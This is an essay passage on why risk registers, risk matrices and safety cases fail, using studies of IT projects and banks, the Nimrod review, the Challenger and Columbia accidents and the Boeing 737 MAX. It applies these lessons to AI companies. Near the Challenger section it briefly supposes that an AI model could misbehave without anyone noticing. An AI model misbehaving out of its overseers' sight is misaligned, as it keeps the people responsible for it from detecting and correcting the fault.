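At this company, a likelihood of 1 means less than 1% a year, and 3 means 5% to 20%. An impact of 3 means a loss of $1 million to $10 million, 4 means up to $100 million, and 5 means anything above that. Many companies also colour the grid of possible scores, with green for the lowest. The theft would be green on this grid, and a busy committee would discuss it last.

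Suppose the staff who chose these scores had the following figures in mind.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 6% | $11 million | $0.66 million | 12 |
| Data leak | 19% | $9 million | $1.71 million | 9 |
| Theft of the model | 0.9% | $2 billion | $18 million | 5 |

The scores put the three risks in exactly the wrong order. The likelihood bands are so wide that 6% and 19% get the same score, and the top impact band has no ceiling, so a loss of $2 billion gets the same impact score as a loss of $101 million.

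The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described such faults in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples, which applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One releases an ounce five times an hour, and the other releases ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the second.

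Cox calculated that a typical matrix can reliably rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. If probability falls as impact rises, a random ranking is better than the matrix, as Eight to Late explains. A four-cell grid shows why. Suppose probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and every risk's probability equals 0.75 minus its impact. A risk at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, and its size (probability times impact) is 0.14. A risk with an impact of 0.65 and a probability of 0.10 is rated medium because it is high on one scale, but its size is only 0.065. Every risk rated low in this example is larger than every risk rated medium. Harms from AI probably follow a similar pattern, since the worst are likely to be the rarest.

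A register that ranks risks badly has not necessarily decayed into paperwork, because a committee that moved money according to the wrong scores would still be using it. Researchers had to ask people whether they used registers at all.

### What project managers leave out

For *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, Kutsch and Hall (2010) interviewed 18 people who ran IT projects with budgets from £8,000 to £1 billion. They were looking for risks that managers knew about and chose to ignore, and 15 of the 18 described some.

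The managers had several reasons. Some considered only technical risks because these were easy to describe, and one admitted that the risks his team looked for did not really threaten the project. Others could not agree on whether a risk was real. In one consortium, member firms that competed elsewhere suspected each other of hidden agendas. Others kept quiet because they were bidding for a contract and thought a frank list of risks would lose it, and one of them did not want to be "the doomsayer". Some organisations treated any risk as fiction until it happened and then dealt with the crisis.

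Only the managers who feared losing a contract are clear evidence for the premise that honest estimates have bad consequences for the people who hold them. The rest were mostly saving effort, following habit or failing to agree. Whatever the reason, the formal process could continue while leaving out the risks that mattered. One manager said colleagues saw a risk assessment "merely as putting a tick in the box", and another said people felt they were managing risk as long as a register existed somewhere.

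Kutsch and Hall deliberately chose projects with extreme difficulties, so 15 out of 18 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Together, the three managers who described no deliberate omissions rated only one stage of their risk process as ineffective. All three ran projects that lasted six months or less, but so did three of the managers who had ignored risks.

Kutsch, Denyer and colleagues (2013), in *Does risk matter?*, traced how managers had handled risks that led to significant events in 21 IT projects at ten organisations. In 16 of the projects, the manager stopped following the prescribed process before carrying out any response. In most projects, the majority of the risks that staff had formally identified and assessed had no owner and no treatment.

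Cranfield University's *Bridging the risk gap* summarises this research and gives average losses at each stage. Managers identified 94 of every 100 knowable risks behind critical incidents. They disregarded 18% of these during assessment, which left 77, and took no active steps on 28% of those, which left about 55. Nearly half of the total loss therefore came after managers had listed a risk and accepted that it was real, so a better scoring system would not have prevented it.

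The method probably makes registers look worse than they are, because a risk that a manager keeps from causing an event never enters the sample.

Even so, these studies complicate the argument about rare harms. IT projects often run late or over budget, and everyone finds out within months. If registers decay on these projects too, the difficulty of refuting a low estimate cannot be the only cause, and it may matter less than the bank studies suggested.

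Drummond (2011), in *MIS and Illusions of Control*, proposed a psychological explanation in which managers mistake the register, which shows only part of the situation, for the situation itself. Working diligently on the register may then give them an illusion of control. Her discussion paper drew replies. Budzier (2011), in *The Risk of Risk Registers*, argued that managing risk means managing discourse rather than tools. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defended the register as an effective tool that organisations can implement badly.

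Drummond and Liu disagree about what a company should do. If Drummond is right, a more complete register could make managers more complacent. Liu thinks the company should keep the register and run it properly. Drummond's explanation doesn't fit everyone Kutsch and Hall interviewed, since a manager who talks about ticking boxes has no illusions about the register.

### Risks that start above the risk manager

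Some risks never get into a register because of who creates them. Cass Business School's *Roads to Ruin* examined 18 case studies of corporate crises, most of them after 2000, including those at Enron, Northern Rock and BP's Texas City refinery. It describes a "glass ceiling" that kept risk managers and internal auditors from reporting on risks created by more senior people, such as those arising from the company's strategy or its chief executive's behaviour.

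Shell's internal auditors warned twice that bonuses tied to the company's oil reserves might encourage staff to inflate the figures. In 2004 Shell revealed that it had overstated its reserves by about 23%, and it abolished the bonuses only afterwards. The auditors had recorded the risk, but they could not change a pay scheme that benefited the executives above them.

The study's main example is the French bank Société Générale, where the trader Jérôme Kerviel lost nearly €5 billion. Colleagues had reported more than 70 oddities in his trading, but the compliance officer could neither challenge him nor get his superiors' attention. Kerviel was not a senior executive, so the case is more about the low status of compliance staff than about risks created by senior executives.

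An AI company's register could have the same gap. It might list model theft but omit that the chief executive has promised investors a launch date that allows two weeks for safety testing, because the person who keeps the register reports to the chief executive.

Airmic, an association for risk managers, commissioned *Roads to Ruin*, and one of the study's main recommendations is to raise the status of risk managers. That may be good advice, but it also suits the association's members.

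### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case should be harder to neglect than a risk register, because it has to contain an argument. It divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, such as "a fuel leak cannot reach a hot surface", with evidence for each. A reader can look for the claim with the weakest support.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of a type that entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

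Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not properly assessed the danger from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. The ministry's project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on an inadequate basis.

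The Review traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then only had to document what everyone already believed, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The flying record was weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, even 30 years without an accident could not rule out an accident risk of almost 10% a year across the fleet.

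The Nimrod case fits the premise that documents are easier to check than risks, since three organisations treated an incomplete analysis as finished. It gives less support to the idea that people hide high estimates, because nobody had calculated one and suppressed it. The organisations did not look hard enough to find one, partly because the aircraft was already flying and no launch depended on the answer.

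Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". He wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and produced by the people who operate the equipment. Readers are more likely to finish a short document and notice any errors in it.

### Safety work and the safety of work

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan offer a way to describe what happened without assuming bad faith. In "Safety work versus the safety of work" (2019), they define safety work as what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well the organisation protects people from harm while they do their jobs, which more safety work does not necessarily improve.

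Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds according to what it achieves.

| Kind of safety work | What it achieves | Invented example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirms that the organisation cares about safety | The chief executive opens a meeting with a talk on responsibility |
| Demonstrated | Satisfies outsiders | The company publishes a report for regulators |
| Administrative | Meets the organisation's own rules | A manager updates the register before the quarterly deadline |
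| Physical | Changes the work or its surroundings | An engineer removes a model's access to the payment system |

Only physical safety work reduces danger directly, but the other kinds can help indirectly. For example, a report to regulators may lead someone to notice the payment system. The other kinds also meet real needs, because a company that cannot satisfy its regulator may have to close. This helps explain why staff keep doing safety work with little evidence behind it. Power's account depends heavily on fear of blame, whereas Rae and Provan's would apply even in a company where nobody feared blame.

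### Registers that changed decisions

The best evidence that risk documents can stay useful comes from a company where another risk document was neglected. Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone (2010), in *The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management*, followed three Italian firms from 2002 to 2008 and interviewed 23 managers, some of them several times. One firm, which they call Cicero, is a telecommunications company with about 3,000 employees.

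The company Cicero introduced enterprise risk management (ERM) in 2005 because the code for listed companies strongly recommended it. Managers rated their risks high, medium or low. After the first year, the workshops stopped, and the chief risk officer dealt with managers only through an annual questionnaire and a final report. When interviewed, the head of management control, who ran the budget, no longer recognised the name "ERM".

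The company's security department meanwhile ran its own assessment of IT risks. It asked the business units about 130 questions on topics such as network access and malicious software, and the units scored each risk from 1 to 10 for probability, impact and vulnerability. This scoring has the same mathematical faults as any other risk matrix. But the security staff then discussed the answers with managers and drew up a plan. The head of security negotiated funding for the plan, first with the divisions and then with the executive committee.

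Both processes had the same chief executive, market and employees, so none of these can explain why only one process affected spending. The IT assessment had an owner who understood the technology, managers could answer its questions from their own work, and it ended in a budget. It also covered failures that customers would notice at once, which fits the premise about rare harms, because a manager who scored network failures too low would soon be embarrassed. IT was also central to Cicero's business, so managers might have taken any assessment of it seriously.

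Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, found large differences between banks, based on 75 interviews at two banks from 2001 to 2005 and 53 at five others from 2006 to 2010. Risk staff at the bank she calls Fraser Bank tried to express every risk as economic capital, the amount needed to cover losses in all but the very worst cases. When their new model gave the fastest-growing division a high figure, the division spent two years attacking the method and the team leader's motives, until he and his team left. His successor, who came from that division, produced a method that raised the figures for all divisions, and everyone approved it.

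Fraser Bank's figures affected pay, so they had not become paperwork. But they were partly negotiated, and the person who first reported an unwelcome figure had lost his job or resigned over it.

Risk officers at another bank, Goethebank, trusted their models only to indicate trends. Divisional risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes of a meeting on quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that nobody could quantify. The chief risk officer joined strategy discussions. Even so, when the team that calculated economic capital noticed a worsening trend in the insurance division's shares in 2002, managers acted only after the division had lost money.

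At a third bank, risk officers had to approve every large loan. One of them refused a loan to a sugar company with good accounts because it depended on government subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. This is a single success, reported by the officer who made the decision. At two banks that concentrated on measurement, by contrast, risk officers considered strategic decisions someone else's job, and both banks lost heavily in the financial crisis.

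In Mikes's cases, the risk officers who changed decisions had timely access to the decision-makers, whatever their view of models, so the cases do not show that judgement is better than numbers. The chief risk officer of another bank that relied on models received a list of its nine largest positions at nine every morning. He accepted that the figures might be wrong, because verified ones would arrive too late to use. The unverified figures gave him influence with the board.

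Good discussion of risk can be hard to show to outsiders. *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo, 2017) compared two large organisations in Italy between 2004 and 2011. One relied on standard templates, which did not suit local needs. The other relied on conversations between risk staff and managers, and its risk management became so much a part of ordinary work that it left little visible evidence. People became dissatisfied in both. An AI company that took the second approach might make better decisions but still fail to satisfy an auditor.

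Grassin-Drake (2016) interviewed risk managers, executives and board members in industries from banking to retail for *Risk Management Unveiling and Taming Danger*. Many risk managers looked for new risks by asking open-ended questions, which she calls "creative challenge", and then used audit routines to assess and monitor what they found. On this evidence, a register does little harm when it records risks that people found by other means. However, the interviews report how risk managers see their own work, and their colleagues might describe it differently.

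### How far a few cases support a general claim

These case studies show how ordinary staff can keep up a risk document that nobody uses, without fraud and without anyone planning it. Cicero and some of the banks show that this is not inevitable.

Studies and inquiries that start from disasters are poor at showing how often companies neglect their risk registers or how much damage that neglect does. Suppose that 70 of 100 companies neglect their registers, and that neglect has no effect on the chance of a crisis, which is 10% for every company. On average, ten companies will have a crisis, and seven of those will have neglected their registers. A researcher who studied only those ten would find neglect in most of them and might blame it for the crises. To see the mistake, the researcher would have to check the other 90 companies, where 70% also neglect their registers. *Roads to Ruin* and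 the Nimrod Review both started from disasters, so neither can rule this mistake out.

Little research starts from the registers themselves, and *Redesigning risk frameworks and registers* (Donnelly, Clement and colleagues, 2012) noted that few studies had looked at what registers do within firms. Researchers could run a better test by picking companies at random, recording which register entries led someone to spend money or change a plan, and following the companies for several years. That might settle whether a neglected register makes a company less safe from common failures such as IT outages. Catastrophes are too rare to test this way, which is also the problem with estimating their risk, so researchers could measure only whether people had used the register.

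## Challenger: a probability that nobody had calculated

NASA's space shuttle programme is a rare case in which an organisation estimated a tiny probability of catastrophe and the catastrophe happened soon enough to test the estimate. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight.

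Two solid rocket boosters, built in segments, helped lift each shuttle off the ground. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments to keep hot gas in. A seal in Challenger's right booster failed, a flame reached the external fuel tank, and the vehicle broke up.

The engineering journalist Ennis recalls that the temperature at the launch site that morning was about −1°C. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that such cold could stop the seals from working. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reports that Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay. Robison, Hoeker and Young, writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, add that the engineers had asked for data to explain a massive gas leak past the seals on a launch a year earlier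 but never received it.

### Where the figures came from

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

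The engineers' figure was consistent with the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, because the count included the first few flights of new ones. He thought special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

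NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. In a 1985 safety analysis, they wrote that for the shuttle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0" and that crewed programmes used engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA produced such analyses because the shuttle was going to launch the Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium that an accident could scatter. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes three. The first found that solid rockets had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded it, "apparently per sponsor direction".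 It said the boosters' record suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis, which put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

Feynman found a similar spread in estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
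| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only problems not yet discovered | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman worked out his own figure with a few lines of arithmetic. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess amounted to at least one surprise in 500 engine flights.

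The estimates from Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to management's than to those of the engineers at Marshall, so the table doesn't divide neatly into honest engineers and optimistic managers. Rocketdyne's engineers were also judging their own company's product.

Management's 1 in 100,000 appears as the chance of a booster failure, of an engine failure and of losing the whole shuttle. These can't all be right, because if the boosters and the engines each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle, the total would already be 1 in 50,000 without counting the fuel tank or the heat shield. The number seems to have been a way of writing "very safe". Difficulty can't explain why management didn't have a better one, since Ullian's estimate needed one division and NASA had already paid for a study that contained the data.

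### How the safety criteria loosened

Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review to certify that the shuttle was fit to fly. Feynman read the records and found that the criteria had gradually become less strict. If a shuttle had flown with a fault and returned, officials often treated that flight as evidence that they could accept the fault again.

The O-rings are Feynman's main example. On flight 51-C in January 1985, hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge was designed not to crack at all, so the crack shows the design has failed. NASA had likewise designed the rings not to erode, and nobody understood why some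 joints eroded more than others.

NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted and others were half. A ring predicted to erode by one-third of its radius could therefore easily erode by two-thirds, which would use up half the supposed margin.

NASA loosened its rule for the turbine blades in the main engines' fuel pumps one step at a time. It started from an aviation rule under which two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the period it wanted to certify.

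1. NASA often replaced large parts of its engines, so it applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines.
2. Blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time, in the spirit of the rule, would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds. NASA set the limit at 1,375.
3. Some officials then argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke. By that definition, no engine had failed.

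Feynman accepted that the last argument might be correct, because cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Each step had an argument behind it, and NASA could keep certifying engines throughout. But anyone who read only the certificates would not have known that the meaning of "failure" had changed.

The shuttle's software team had avoided this. A separate group tested each new program the way a suspicious customer would, and the team traced the origin of every error it found, only about six in the history of the programme. The testers' job was to find faults, and what counted as a fault did not change from year to year. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the tests were expensive and the software worked so well.

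### The estimate that NASA gave up

During the Apollo programme, NASA calculated the risk of a whole mission and put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". Jones writes that NASA's administrator felt "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. His account draws on Bell and Esch's *The Space Shuttle* (1989), which describes how NASA relied on careful design instead of probabilistic risk assessment until Challenger. According to a National Academies audit after the accident, NASA still officially defined risk in the 1980s as "the chance (qualitative)" of losing people or equipment.

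Stopping the analysis because of its result is a clear example of the second premise, that a high estimate has bad consequences for whoever holds it. But the administrator also had a reason to distrust the number. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain that analysts had largely overestimated the risk of some Apollo missions because they used cautious figures for each subsystem. Suppose a mission depends on 300 parts, each 99.9% reliable. The chance that all of them work is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If the analysts cautiously put each part at 99%, the calculated chance falls to 4.9%.

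Apollo went on to land astronauts in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The landings don't entirely refute the estimate. Jones thinks fear of failure, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, drove engineers to make the spacecraft safer. Still, NASA could have corrected the inputs and kept the method.

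Jones calls NASA's decision to stop estimating risk the fundamental cause of the shuttle accidents. Without a risk estimate, designers put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and left out an escape system. But the missing analysis is probably not the only cause, because when NASA did have data, in the Galileo study, it overrode them. The shuttle was politically vulnerable, and NASA had already exaggerated how often it would fly and how much money it would save. A high risk estimate at the design stage would have faced the same political pressure.

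### Scoring the estimates

In 2011 NASA calculated the risk of each early shuttle flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the agency's latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, to the shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes Florida Today's report that the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give 1 in 12 for the first flight. They also list two estimates from before the Challenger accident, by the J. H. Wiggins Company in 1982 and the analyst R. K. Weatherwax in 1983.

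| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins (engineering judgement) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% to 0.25% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 20% |
| Weatherwax (failure data) | 1 in 35 | 36% |
| NASA in 2011 | 1 in 10 | 20% |

The accident was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's. But the flight record fits 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 equally well, so the case for 1 in 10 rests on the later model. The model's estimate may be somewhat too high, because it implies two or three losses in the first 25 flights and there was one, though the difference could easily be luck. If that estimate is right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of 10 and management by a factor of 10,000.

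John Shannon, the shuttle's programme manager in 2011, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". He was partly right. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found then, mainly because of dangers that the Challenger and Columbia accidents later revealed. An honest team would have reported a risk of about 1 in 50. That estimate would have been too low, but astronauts and Congress would have learned from it that the shuttle was far more dangerous than an airliner.

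Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Each safe return increased the managers' confidence without making the next flight much safer. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss could not rule out a risk as high as 1 in 10.

### Did the managers break the rules or follow them?

The Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell senior shuttle officials. On this view, managers under pressure to launch on time went ahead despite a known danger.

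The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to confirm this. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report suggested "amoral, calculating managers". When she read the original documents in the National Archives, she found that many apparent violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, a waiver of a launch restriction recorded a formal risk assessment, but the commission thought that managers who signed one were ignoring the restriction. Reviewers had used the standard process to class the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

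Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation come to accept a departure from the original standard as normal because each new departure is only slightly larger than the last. She wrote, "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster." The paperwork was in order, and it recorded how NASA had persuaded itself to fly with damaged seals.

The archives support Vaughan's claim that managers followed procedure, but this doesn't show that they were free of schedule pressure. The managers also kept defending their decision after the accident, which is weaker evidence because people who had knowingly taken the risk would have had good reason to do the same.

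The decision made the night before the launch fits both explanations. Jones writes that the formal process required quantitative data, rather than engineers' concerns, to cancel a launch. Thiokol's engineers had requested some of this data but never received it, so a manager who rejected their warning could be both following the rule and overriding a known danger. The rule also made engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

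Feynman's account of the engines suggests how the two explanations fit together. Engineers often could not meet the original criteria in time for scheduled launches, so people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". Schedule pressure explains why the criteria were always loosened, while Vaughan's account shows how the people loosening them could believe they were being careful. Feynman thought managers might have given the 1 in 100,000 figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might sincerely have believed it.

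The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers knowingly took a reckless risk, NASA should have replaced them and given engineers a protected way to reach someone who could stop a launch. If the whole programme had got used to damaged seals, new managers would have inherited the same waivers and habits, so NASA would have needed outsiders who compared each anomaly with the original design requirement instead of with the previous flight. Vaughan thought the commission's explanation suited NASA because the agency could remove some managers, fix the joint and carry on without admitting how dangerous the shuttle was.

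### Columbia as a test of the remedy

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the boosters, set up a safety office that reported directly to its administrator, and resumed probabilistic risk assessment. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. During launch, foam from the external tank had hit the left wing at about 775 feet per second, according to the investigators' findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on re-entry, and seven more astronauts died.

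NASA's calculated risk had become far more realistic by then.

| Date | NASA's estimate of the risk per flight |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 (unpublished) | 1 in 234 |
| Around the time of the Columbia accident | 1 in 145 |
| 2005 | About 1 in 100 |
| 2003–2010, full assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* gives a figure of 1 in 145, and The New York Times (2005) gives 1 in 100. The Times noted that the actual record was two losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. Columbia's loss is consistent with the estimate of 1 in 145. NASA flew 88 missions after Challenger, up to and including Columbia's last. At 1 in 145, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 88 flights is 46%, so anyone who took the estimate seriously should have thought a second accident almost as likely as not.

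The estimates still left out important dangers. The 1995 assessment covered the propulsion and three of the orbiter's systems but ignored meteoroids and orbital debris. Including the highest level of that risk NASA would accept raised the total to 1 in 84, according to a National Academies report. In 1998 a change in how NASA applied foam to the tank led to more foam strikes on the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the total risk by about 80%. NASA's calculated risk nevertheless fell that year, partly because the 1998 analysis left out interactions between the shuttle's elements.

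NASA knew that foam had damaged earlier shuttles and had kept flying, as it had with the O-rings. Vaughan contributed to the Columbia investigation, which concluded that the two accidents had the same organisational causes. The pattern persisted even though most of the managers had changed in the 17 years between them, which counts against blaming a few individuals. Schedule pressure also continued after the reforms. The investigators found that the shuttle's manager was still responsible for safety, launch dates and cost, and that safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

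Columbia only partly fits Vaughan's account of people following the rules. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* reports that mission managers held five status meetings during the 16-day flight, although NASA's policy required one every day.

NASA relied more on its risk assessment over time. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a presentation on the programme, describes how managers first used it to judge proposed upgrades, and later used it in readiness reviews and decisions during flights, including whether to send a shuttle to the Hubble telescope. The assessment had not become paperwork, if the test is whether decision-makers use it.

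Managers could still put a launch date ahead of an honest risk rating. In June 2006 reviewers rated the danger from foam on the next flight as "probable/catastrophic", which technically ruled out a launch. NASASpaceflight's *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (2006) reports that managers went ahead despite documented protests. The shuttle returned safely, but one safe flight is very little evidence about who was right. The managers may have had good reasons. But they had to overrule a written warning in front of their colleagues, and outsiders could see that they had done it, whereas the official figure in 1986 contained no warning to overrule.

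### What applies to other organisations

Any organisation that reviews its own anomalies can loosen its criteria as NASA did. Suppose an AI company promises not to release a model if testers can get past its safeguards within 40 hours. Testers succeed after 30 hours, but the safety team notes that they were unusually skilled and grants an exception. The next model lasts 22 hours, which the team calls comparable to the last one. A year later, the company has halved its standard to 20 hours, with a signed explanation for each decision. An outsider who compared the latest result with the original 40 hours would notice the decline, so every later review should include the original rule.

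The software testers' practice would also work at an AI company, since it depends on who does the testing and what counts as an error. So would Benjamin and colleagues' advice to leave a margin between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable one. The right size for that margin is less certain, because the factor of five comes from the shuttle, which was built largely on proven rocket technology. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run. A new kind of technology may need a larger margin than the shuttle did, and an AI company would have no similar record of failures to calculate it from.

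The biggest difference between Challenger and advanced AI is that there is no record of how often AI systems have caused catastrophes. Ullian had nearly 2,900 rocket flights to count, so Feynman could show that management's figure was absurd without a theory of why boosters fail. NASA also recovered used boosters, so engineers could measure O-ring erosion, but an AI model that misbehaves unnoticed leaves no damaged part to examine. An AI safety team could copy all of NASA's later reforms and still not know whether its estimate was closer to the engineers' 1 in 100 or the managers' 1 in 100,000.

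## Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard category that decided how much analysis was done

Airliner manufacturers have the long accident records that AI safety teams lack, and regulators require them to keep each kind of failure below a stated probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated such a failure two categories below "catastrophic".

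### What the software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made the nose more likely to pitch up near a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the reading was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

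Boeing slides from November 2018, printed in the record of a hearing (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), describe what a false reading could do. MCAS relied on a single vane on any one flight. If that vane gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

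If the pilots undid 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees after each activation, three activations would leave the stabiliser 3 degrees out of position, further than a single activation could move it. According to the slides, repeated activations could move the stabiliser so far that pulling on the column would no longer compensate. The pilots could disable MCAS with cutout switches, but first they had to recognise the problem.

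### How a category sets a probability

Before certification, a manufacturer works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, and sorts the failures into categories by severity. Each category has its own limit on how often a failure in it may occur.

| Hazard category | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
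| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, and a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with most of those on board | 1 in a billion |

The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

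The category also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. They also work backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so it did not have to do either analysis, as Indonesia's accident investigators noted in their final report on the Lion Air crash.

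The hazard category can determine whether a design passes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vane gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours. If the resulting failure is classified as major, a design with one vane passes with a factor of ten to spare. If it is classified as catastrophic, the false readings are 1,000 times too frequent, and the design also breaks the rule on single failures. The engineers would then have to make MCAS compare both vanes. If the vanes failed independently, both would give false readings in the same hour only once in a trillion hours.

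Someone has to choose the category before anyone does the detailed analysis that could show it is wrong. AI developers' capability thresholds determine safeguards in much the same way.

### Why Boeing rated MCAS below catastrophic

The rating depended on Boeing and the FAA's assumption that a crew would notice an unwanted stabiliser movement within one second and respond within another three. MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the crew took ten.

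After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not depend on a single part, because the "trained pilot" was also part of the system. Aircraft designers often count on pilots this way, but pilots sometimes fail too. In the invented example, if one crew in 100 responded too slowly, the false readings would cause one crash every 100 million flight hours, ten times the permitted rate. Boeing's rating left out the risk of a slow response because it was based on what would happen when the crew responded as expected.

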